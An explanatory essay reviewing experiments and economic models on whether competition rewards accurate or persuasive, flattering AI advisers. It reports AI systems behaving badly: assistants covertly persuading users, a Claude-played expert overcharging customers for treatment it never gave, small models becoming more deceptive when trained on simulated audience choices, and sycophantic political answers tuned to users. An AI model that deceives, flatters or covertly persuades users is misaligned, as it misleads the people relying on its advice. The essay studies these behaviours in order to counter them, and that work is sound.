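People act on an AI's arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. When participants made a new donation decision four and a half months later, there was no detectable difference. In the same project, the AI's effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

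Shoppers don't seem to regret being persuaded, at least at first. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an AI assistant promoted sponsored products. Participants chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time even when they were warned and the products were labeled, and 40.7% of the time when the assistant tried to hide the promotion. When offered cash instead of the product they had chosen, they kept their choice about as often as people the assistant hadn't tried to persuade. But they hadn't used the products yet, so they had no new reason to change their minds.

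The best evidence on whether people would keep using a persuasive assistant comes from a field experiment with 3,160 American voters in 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chat app the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

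The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Part of the reason is that the assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. By comparison, conversations designed to debunk conspiracy theories reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite.

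Even this mild persuasion seems to have cost the assistant some goodwill:

| Outcome | Effect of quiet persuasion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Seemed to be trying to persuade | +0.128 |
| Seemed biased | +0.120 |
| Willingness to keep using it | −0.113 |
| Willingness to recommend it | −0.113 |
| Trust in it | no detectable change |

Willingness to keep using the assistant fell by about 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which is only just statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The number of messages people sent didn't change detectably, but this is weak evidence about loyalty because the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

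The assistant always argued against what users believed, so users may have disliked the disagreement rather than the persuasion. The conspiracy-promoting AI got better ratings, which hints that an assistant might have gained users by pushing people further in the direction they already leaned. The experiment also didn't vary accuracy, so it can't show whether false political claims would put users off more than true ones.

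Velez and colleagues also tested whether open persuasion would be less appealing. They generated openly persuasive replies to 437 opening messages from the experiment and used a reward model to compare them with the quieter replies. The quieter replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. No users rated the replies, but training with such a reward model may discourage an assistant from lecturing people about politics.

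A reputation for political bias could also make an assistant less influential. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) had GPT-4.1 argue for the consensus view among academic economists and found that it persuaded people less when they saw it as biased. In the debates, by contrast, a Chinese label lowered people's trust in a chatbot but not its influence. Perhaps people discount an argument more when they think the chatbot opposes their side than when they only distrust the company behind it.

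Commercial assistants don't usually behave like the persuaders in these experiments. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) sent several models the same questions from scripted users who differed only in their stated politics. GPT consistently adjusted its answers to suit the user, while Google's Gemma almost always refused to take a position. Claude refused most users, and Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. None of these models argued with every user, and GPT's behavior is closer to sycophancy than to persuasion.

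No experiment described here varied an assistant's accuracy and persuasiveness separately and then let people choose which assistant to keep. Researchers have simulated competition for voters and customers, but simulated audiences can't show for certain what real people would do. A direct test could offer people two equally persuasive assistants, restrict one to accurate claims, and let them switch freely for several months. If half the participants also received regular fact-checks, the test would show whether people choose the more accurate assistant once they can tell which one it is.

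## Competition between advisers: what economic models and simulations predict

Economic models are the best guide to whether competition would favour accurate or persuasive assistants until researchers let people switch freely between the two for several months. Much of the relevant theory is about newspapers, which also sell information to people who already have opinions and often can't find out who was right. Two well-known models from 2005 reach different conclusions about whether more competition makes news more accurate, mainly because they differ in what they assume readers want.

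### Customers who want the truth

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, assume that readers want only the truth. A newspaper's owners want a reputation for accuracy, because it brings future sales. But readers often can't tell whether a story was right, so they judge the newspaper partly by how plausible its stories are. If it reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor sources. The owners therefore have a reason to hold back surprising news, even when they believe it.

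The same thing can happen with an AI adviser. Suppose a landlord is 80% sure that a clause in a lease is enforceable rather than void. She asks an adviser that is equally likely to be perfect (always right) or ordinary (right 90% of the time), and she assumes that both types report honestly. The company behind the adviser wants her to think it is perfect. If the adviser is ordinary and its evidence suggests that the clause is void, would saying so serve the company's aim?

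1. **How likely B is.** The evidence correctly points to B in 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all cases and wrongly points to B in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. When it says B, the chance that B is true is therefore 18/26, or 69%.
2. **What the landlord concludes without checking.** A perfect adviser says A 80% of the time, and an honest ordinary one says A 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). After hearing A, she puts the chance that the adviser is perfect at 0.80/(0.80 + 0.74), or 52%. After hearing B, she puts it at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.26), or 43%.
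3. **What she concludes if she checks.** A right answer raises the chance to 1/(1 + 0.9), or 53%. A wrong answer reduces it to zero, since a perfect adviser never makes mistakes.
4. **Which answer is better for the company.** If she checks with probability *c*, the adviser's expected reputation is:

   - Saying B: (1 − *c*) × 0.435 + *c* × 0.692 × 0.526
   - Saying A: (1 − *c*) × 0.519 + *c* × 0.308 × 0.526

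The two are equal when *c* is about 0.295, so the adviser does better by being honest once the landlord checks more than about 30% of answers. If she were only 60% sure of A at first, checking about 5% would be enough. People with strong opinions therefore have to check much more to get honest advice.

The landlord naively assumes that an ordinary adviser is honest, whereas readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's full model allow for slant. Under their formula, with no checking, an ordinary adviser says A in 23% of the cases where its evidence points to B, so it says A exactly as often as a perfect adviser would. The 30% threshold stays the same. This pandering does the most damage when the landlord is wrong. If the clause is void, an ordinary adviser tells her so 69% of the time, compared with 90% if it reported its evidence honestly. The company may lose too, because she would pay more for honest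 advice.

More competition helps in this model because each additional rival makes readers more likely to hear about a mistake. Gentzkow and Shapiro suppose that one newspaper publishes a story first and its rivals then learn the truth and report it. If the landlord has a 10% chance of discovering the truth by herself and each rival adviser independently has a 10% chance of revealing it to her, three rivals would raise the total to 34%, enough to make honesty the adviser's better strategy. But if one company owned all the advisers and they were equally good, adding more would change nothing, because each would have a reason to confirm what the others had said.

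Gentzkow and Shapiro offer some evidence for their view that checking reduces bias. Sports editors at the New York Times showed no overall favouritism towards New York's two American football teams when predicting results from 1994 to 2000. Local fans might have enjoyed some favouritism, but they would have known the score within days. The evidence about competition is weaker. Television coverage of the 2000 presidential candidates was more even-handed in more competitive markets, but these markets may have differed in other ways.

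The economic model assumes that rival advisers learn the truth, which is doubtful for AI. A second assistant may give the landlord the same wrong answer if both AI models were trained on similar material. If two apps run on the same underlying model, their agreement is even weaker evidence that they are right.

### Customers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers like to see their beliefs confirmed, although they also dislike blatant slant. A reader's satisfaction is:

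*U* = *ū* − χ*s*² − φ(*n* − *b*)² − *P*

Here *ū* is the basic value of reading the news, *n* is what the newspaper reports, *b* is what the reader believes, *s* is the slant (the report minus the evidence) and *P* is the price. The two weights, χ and φ, measure how much the reader dislikes slant and disagreement. If the evidence is *d*, the report that suits the reader best is a weighted average of belief and evidence:

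*n* = [φ/(φ + χ)] *b* + [χ/(φ + χ)] *d*

Suppose the café owner expects her second shop to make a profit of $40,000, but the evidence points to a loss of $20,000. If she dislikes slant and disagreement equally, she will be happiest with an adviser that predicts a profit of $10,000.

If all customers hold the same belief, a second adviser won't improve accuracy, because both will give the same slanted forecast and compete on price. If customers disagree, a single adviser will aim for the middle if opinions aren't too far apart, but two advisers will divide the market. In the simplest case, where beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to +1, one adviser slants towards −1.5 and the other towards +1.5. Both positions are more extreme than any customer's, because the further apart the advisers are, the less they have to compete on price.

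Someone who consults two advisers with opposite slants can still learn the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer assume that newspapers slant by leaving facts out, not by inventing them, so if one omits the bad news and the other omits the good news, a reader of both papers gets both. They conclude that differences between readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

This remedy may not work with AI. A newspaper prints the same story for everyone, but an assistant can slant its answer towards whatever each user believes. Each user is then like a market where all the customers share one belief, and competition lowers the price without reducing the slant. If a user consults two such assistants, both will slant their answers the same way and leave out the same kind of facts. She would do better to hide her opinion, or to ask one of them as if she held the opposite view.

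The prediction of extreme positions also fits AI poorly. Sellers in this kind of model move apart to avoid competing on price, but most people pay nothing for their AI assistant. When prices are fixed, the standard version of the model predicts that two sellers will both move to the middle.

The two models lead to different predictions about whether making advice easier to check would reduce pandering. It should if people want the truth but can't recognise it, as Gentzkow and Shapiro assume, but it may not if people enjoy agreement for its own sake. Both assumptions probably hold for some questions. In Carro's quiz, many people stopped using an assistant that merely repeated their guesses, which fits a desire for truth. But some GPT-4o users knew the model was being agreeable and valued it anyway.

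### Which answers people check

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers are equally likely to learn the truth whatever the newspaper reports, but real users may accept an answer they expected and investigate one that surprises them. In the landlord's example, if the landlord checks only answers that say B, honesty never benefits the adviser, even if she checks all of them. Saying A leaves the adviser's reputation at 52%, while saying B gives it an average of 36% (0.692 × 0.526). If she instead checks only the answers that agree with her, checking about 24% of them is enough to make honesty the better choice for the adviser.

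A December 2026 paper by the economists Cheng and Reshidi studies this kind of checking when the answer is an estimate, such as the value of a house. Companies advertise how well a model does at, say, graduate mathematics, and they want the user to think it is equally good at valuing houses, but she doesn't know whether it is.

Suppose she believes the house is worth $400,000, and the model's evidence points to $500,000. If the evidence deserves a weight of 0.3, the honest estimate is $430,000. A model as reliable as advertised, whose evidence deserved a weight of 0.97, would say $497,000. Bold answers therefore suggest a reliable model, so the company has a reason to exaggerate. With these weights, which come from the paper's own illustration, the formula gives these estimates:

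| How often she checks | Best estimate for the company |
|---|---|
| Never | $454,000 |
| A quarter of answers, whatever they say | $436,000 |
| Every answer | $432,000 |

This is the opposite of pandering. It differs from the landlord's case because her question had only two possible answers, so a less reliable adviser contradicted her more often than a perfect one did. A less reliable valuer's honest estimates instead stay closer to what the user already believes.

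But the company gains from pandering again if the user checks surprising answers more often. Checks hurt a less reliable model even when its answers are honest, because its estimates tend to be further from the truth. So the company gains by moving some answers closer to what the user expects, which makes her less likely to check them. In one calculation, she never checked an answer that matched her belief, and checked a very surprising one about a quarter of the time. The company did best by moving about 85% of the model's assessments towards her belief.

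Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty the best policy, but if the user checks everything, the exaggeration in the house example is only $2,000. Pandering also fades when the model is nearly as reliable as advertised, which is a reason to publish a model's accuracy separately for each subject.

The paper assumes that users know how the company has trained the model to report, and that they draw the correct statistical conclusions from each answer, which few people could do. It also does not test its theory. In the theory, though, companies have a motive to build an agreeable model even when agreement itself is not rewarded, so removing users' thumbs-up ratings from training might not remove the motive.

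### Users who expect flattery

People may already allow for some flattery. In a simple model by Conlon and Schwardmann, users who know how much an assistant slants its advice can work out what it would have said without the slant. If an assistant always adds 10 percentage points to its estimate of a plan's chance of success, experienced users subtract 10, so only flattery they don't expect can mislead them. This would explain why ordinary chatbots improved some decisions in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment despite being sycophantic, and why extra sycophancy made the advice less useful.

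Users who expect flattery can correct for it, but this puts an honest newcomer at a disadvantage. If the true chance of success is 60% and a flattering assistant says 70%, its users subtract 10 points and correctly conclude 60%. When a frank assistant says 60%, the same users conclude 50%. Until they learn that the newcomer doesn't flatter, it will seem pessimistic and inaccurate. Companies then gain little from flattery, but the first one to stop may still lose customers.

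Discounting flattery also works only if the flattery is predictable and the answer still contains some information. If an assistant calls every plan brilliant, users can't tell from its answers which plans are good. An assistant that flatters users about their marriages but not their spreadsheets may mislead those who discount its praise equally on both subjects.

### Repeat business

A company may also keep its answers accurate to avoid losing customers. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms that buy answers from AI models and resell them. Each firm can pay to check the answers first, but customers can't see whether it does. If a customer receives a made-up answer, the relationship ends.

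In the model, a firm with no future business to lose does no checking. Checking is worthwhile only if the price leaves some profit, since otherwise the firm loses nothing when a customer leaves. Firms also check more when mistakes are very expensive for a larger share of customers, so the model predicts more careful and more expensive services in law and medicine. In the paper's numerical example, firms switch to a more expensive AI model with fewer errors once these customers make up about a quarter of the market.

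This depends on customers noticing a made-up answer as soon as they receive it. A lawyer may look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist, but someone given a subtly wrong diagnosis may keep using the same adviser for years. Customers' threat to leave is weakest for credence goods, such as medical advice, whose quality is hard to judge even after receiving them.

### Trusting an AI expert with money at stake

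*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested whether people would buy such goods from an AI. Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small. Solving it was worth 10 points to the customer, and staying out of the market was worth 1.6. An expert could see which problem the customer had, then provide either a cheap treatment that solved only small problems or an expensive one that solved both. The points affected participants' pay.

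Some customers dealt with human experts and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which acted for a human who would receive its earnings. With no rules to protect customers, 66% of those dealing with humans approached an expert, compared with 44–50% of those dealing with the AI, depending on what data it had seen. When experts were liable, meaning they had to solve the problem, 77–78% of customers approached one, whether the expert was human or AI.

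Customers had good reason to be wary of the AI. Without rules, it always provided the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one, while most human experts were honest with every customer. But the AI was instructed to care only about maximising the expert's payoff, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary assistants behave.

Cheating was nevertheless profitable. In the version where the AI had learned only from the rules of the game, the table shows average earnings for a group of four customers and four experts:

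| Market | Customers' total | Experts' total |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, no rules | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| AI experts, no rules | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| Human experts, liable | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| AI experts, liable | 7.6 | 12.4 |

Without rules, the AI attracted fewer customers but earned more, so dishonesty can be profitable even when it loses customers to a better adviser. Liability protected customers from useless treatment but not from overcharging. The experiment didn't test repeat business, because each customer made one choice under each rule and learned the results only at the end.

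In a further experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to an AI and choose its objective. Many told it to maximise the total earnings of both sides. When customers could see the objective, these experts took business from selfish ones, and the market did better than one with only human experts. This gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. Disclosure can therefore make honesty competitive if customers can rely on it. They could in the experiment because the AI really had the stated objective, but a company's slogan doesn't guarantee that.

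### Models trained to win simulated customers

A company can make its model deceptive without meaning to, by training it on whichever messages audiences choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who read two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. In the more successful method, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

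The table shows how the models trained by this method did against their untrained versions, and how often GPT-4o judged their messages deceptive. In sales, this means misrepresenting the product, and in the other tasks it means disinformation:

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
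| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

The models became more deceptive in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it raised the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80.

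The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look simpler than it is. They pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from two different training methods. The main election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6% of all pitches.

It is also unclear whether deception won the contests. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models with the untrained ones and with each other, but not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages. That comparison would help show whether the audience's choices caused the deception or whether such training makes small models less careful in general.

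Simulated audiences are another difficulty, because GPT-4o-mini's choices may differ from people's. El and Zou tested one of the models on people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This suggests that the gain in sales was real, but not that people would accept the deception. Neither the people nor the simulated customers received the product, so nobody could discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it or leave a bad review. The experiment resembles the version of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model without checking, in which honesty is least likely to win.

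A better simulation would let some customers discover false claims and switch to a competitor. If deception still rose when customers discovered, say, a third of the false claims, the evidence for a race to the bottom would be much stronger.

### Whether early favourites keep their lead

Some researchers worry more about whether a better adviser could replace an early winner than about which adviser wins at first. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many people use. A mediocre early assistant could therefore become hard to displace, especially if it recommends itself and disparages its rivals. Forethought calls this "trust lock-in".

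Gentzkow and Shapiro's model suggests another way this could happen. Suppose an early assistant has convinced the landlord that the clause is 80% likely to be enforceable. Unless she checks, a newcomer that correctly says the clause is void will seem less reliable to her than one that repeats the mistake. The early assistant then benefits because she judges its rivals by the beliefs it helped form.

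The argument holds only if users rarely check the advice and find it hard to leave. It does not fit developers on OpenRouter, who quickly adopt new models and can test them by running code. Even among chat users, an early lead does not guarantee lasting dominance, since ChatGPT's share of the app market has fallen below half. Lock-in seems more plausible for personal or political advice, particularly if an assistant also stores years of a user's conversations. Forethought similarly expects good forecasting tools to win users through their track records, but sees lock-in as the central danger for tools that judge what is misinformation.

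Forethought argues against delaying such tools until they are better, because some tool will come first anyway and people who worry about lock-in shouldn't leave the early market to others. This is persuasive if someone else would build a similar tool at about the same time, but less so if a careful group's own early version would create the market.

Forethought's 2024 essay also recommends showing AI companies and governments, as early as possible, what good AI advice can do. These organisations will have the best models and make some of the most important decisions, so the author wants to impress them enough that they invest. The essay adds that people may support a new method more readily before they know which of their beliefs it will contradict.

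This strategy assumes that a good demonstration leads to use, and that support will last after the first unwelcome answer. Hurricane forecasters provide some evidence for the first assumption. They tested DeepMind's model and soon relied on it, though they could check its forecasts against where storms went. The evidence for the second is less encouraging. Alexander already admired AI forecasters, but he still set their forecasts aside when they gave his favoured treaty a 1–2% chance. To guard against this, a government could decide in advance which decisions need a forecast and require officials to explain in writing why they reject one.

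### Rival systems for rival worldviews

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, has raised the possibility that groups with rival worldviews will each have their own AI systems. A religious community and a secular one, for example, might each trust an assistant that the other considers biased.

Both newspaper models show how this could happen. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's, readers divide because they enjoy agreement. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's, readers can divide even if they all want the truth, because each group thinks the newspaper that shares its assumptions is more reliable. But with two newspapers and two groups, Gentzkow and Shapiro's model also has an outcome where both newspapers are honest and attract readers from each group, and one where a single honest newspaper wins every reader. If readers learn the truth often enough, the biased outcome disappears.

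Gooen's scenario therefore requires beliefs that people can't easily check and something that stops a single assistant from serving both groups. A company whose assistant can agree with conservatives and liberals in separate conversations has no commercial need to choose a side, and at least one audit found GPT adjusting its political answers to the user. A company might still choose a side if customers wanted an adviser that publicly shared their values, or if groups learned that a popular assistant was telling their opponents the opposite.

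Building a model from scratch for each worldview would be very expensive, but changing an existing model's instructions costs almost nothing. Rival systems are therefore more likely to be versions of a few underlying models. They might give the same advice on fixing a program or treating a burn but different answers about abortion.

With openly rival systems, a curious user could at least consult both and see what each left out, as the reader in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model does with two newspapers. This would be an advantage over an assistant that privately agrees with everyone.

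### What would help accurate advisers win

Public track records would help, because one person's check could then inform every customer. Twenty checks on leases would expose most ordinary advisers in the landlord's example, since an adviser that is right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. Real advisers are harder to tell apart, because none is perfect and many are about equally good. Tests of advisers should also include users who argue, because ordinary exam questions didn't reveal the weakness of Naveed and Fain's strongly agreeable model.

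Making answers easier to check should help too, but people need to check the answers they like as well as those they don't. In both the landlord's example and Cheng and Reshidi's model, investigating only the surprising answers encourages the adviser to avoid surprises. An assistant could make checking easier by linking each claim to a source or showing its calculations. A company that buys AI advice could send a random sample of answers to an expert, including those nobody has questioned.

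Audits can detect slant that no single user would see. The 2024 essay suggests that independent evaluators test whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, which would catch an assistant that tells each side what it wants to hear. It also suggests testing whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the AI. This could catch an assistant that misleads people with carefully selected facts, which a check of individual claims would miss. Forethought's later article adds that organisations without the money to build their own tools could still afford to evaluate other people's.

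Auditors need access, independence and a way to reach customers. If individual users don't read an audit, it will win the accurate adviser few of them, although it may still influence organisations that buy AI for thousands of employees. Companies can also tune their models to a known test, as Meta did for Arena's voters, so auditors should keep some questions secret and change them often.

Liability works even if customers never read an audit, because it makes slanting expensive for the company. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a higher cost of slanting reduces the slant whether readers or newspapers bear it. If the cost in the café example tripled, the most profitable adviser would predict a loss of $5,000 instead of a profit of $10,000. That forecast is still too optimistic, but the owner would know to expect a loss.

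Too much liability could make companies refuse difficult questions or bury their answers in warnings. Liability also depends on someone being able to show that the advice was bad. A court can establish that an assistant gave the wrong deadline for a tax return, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the assistant should have told someone to apologise to her sister.
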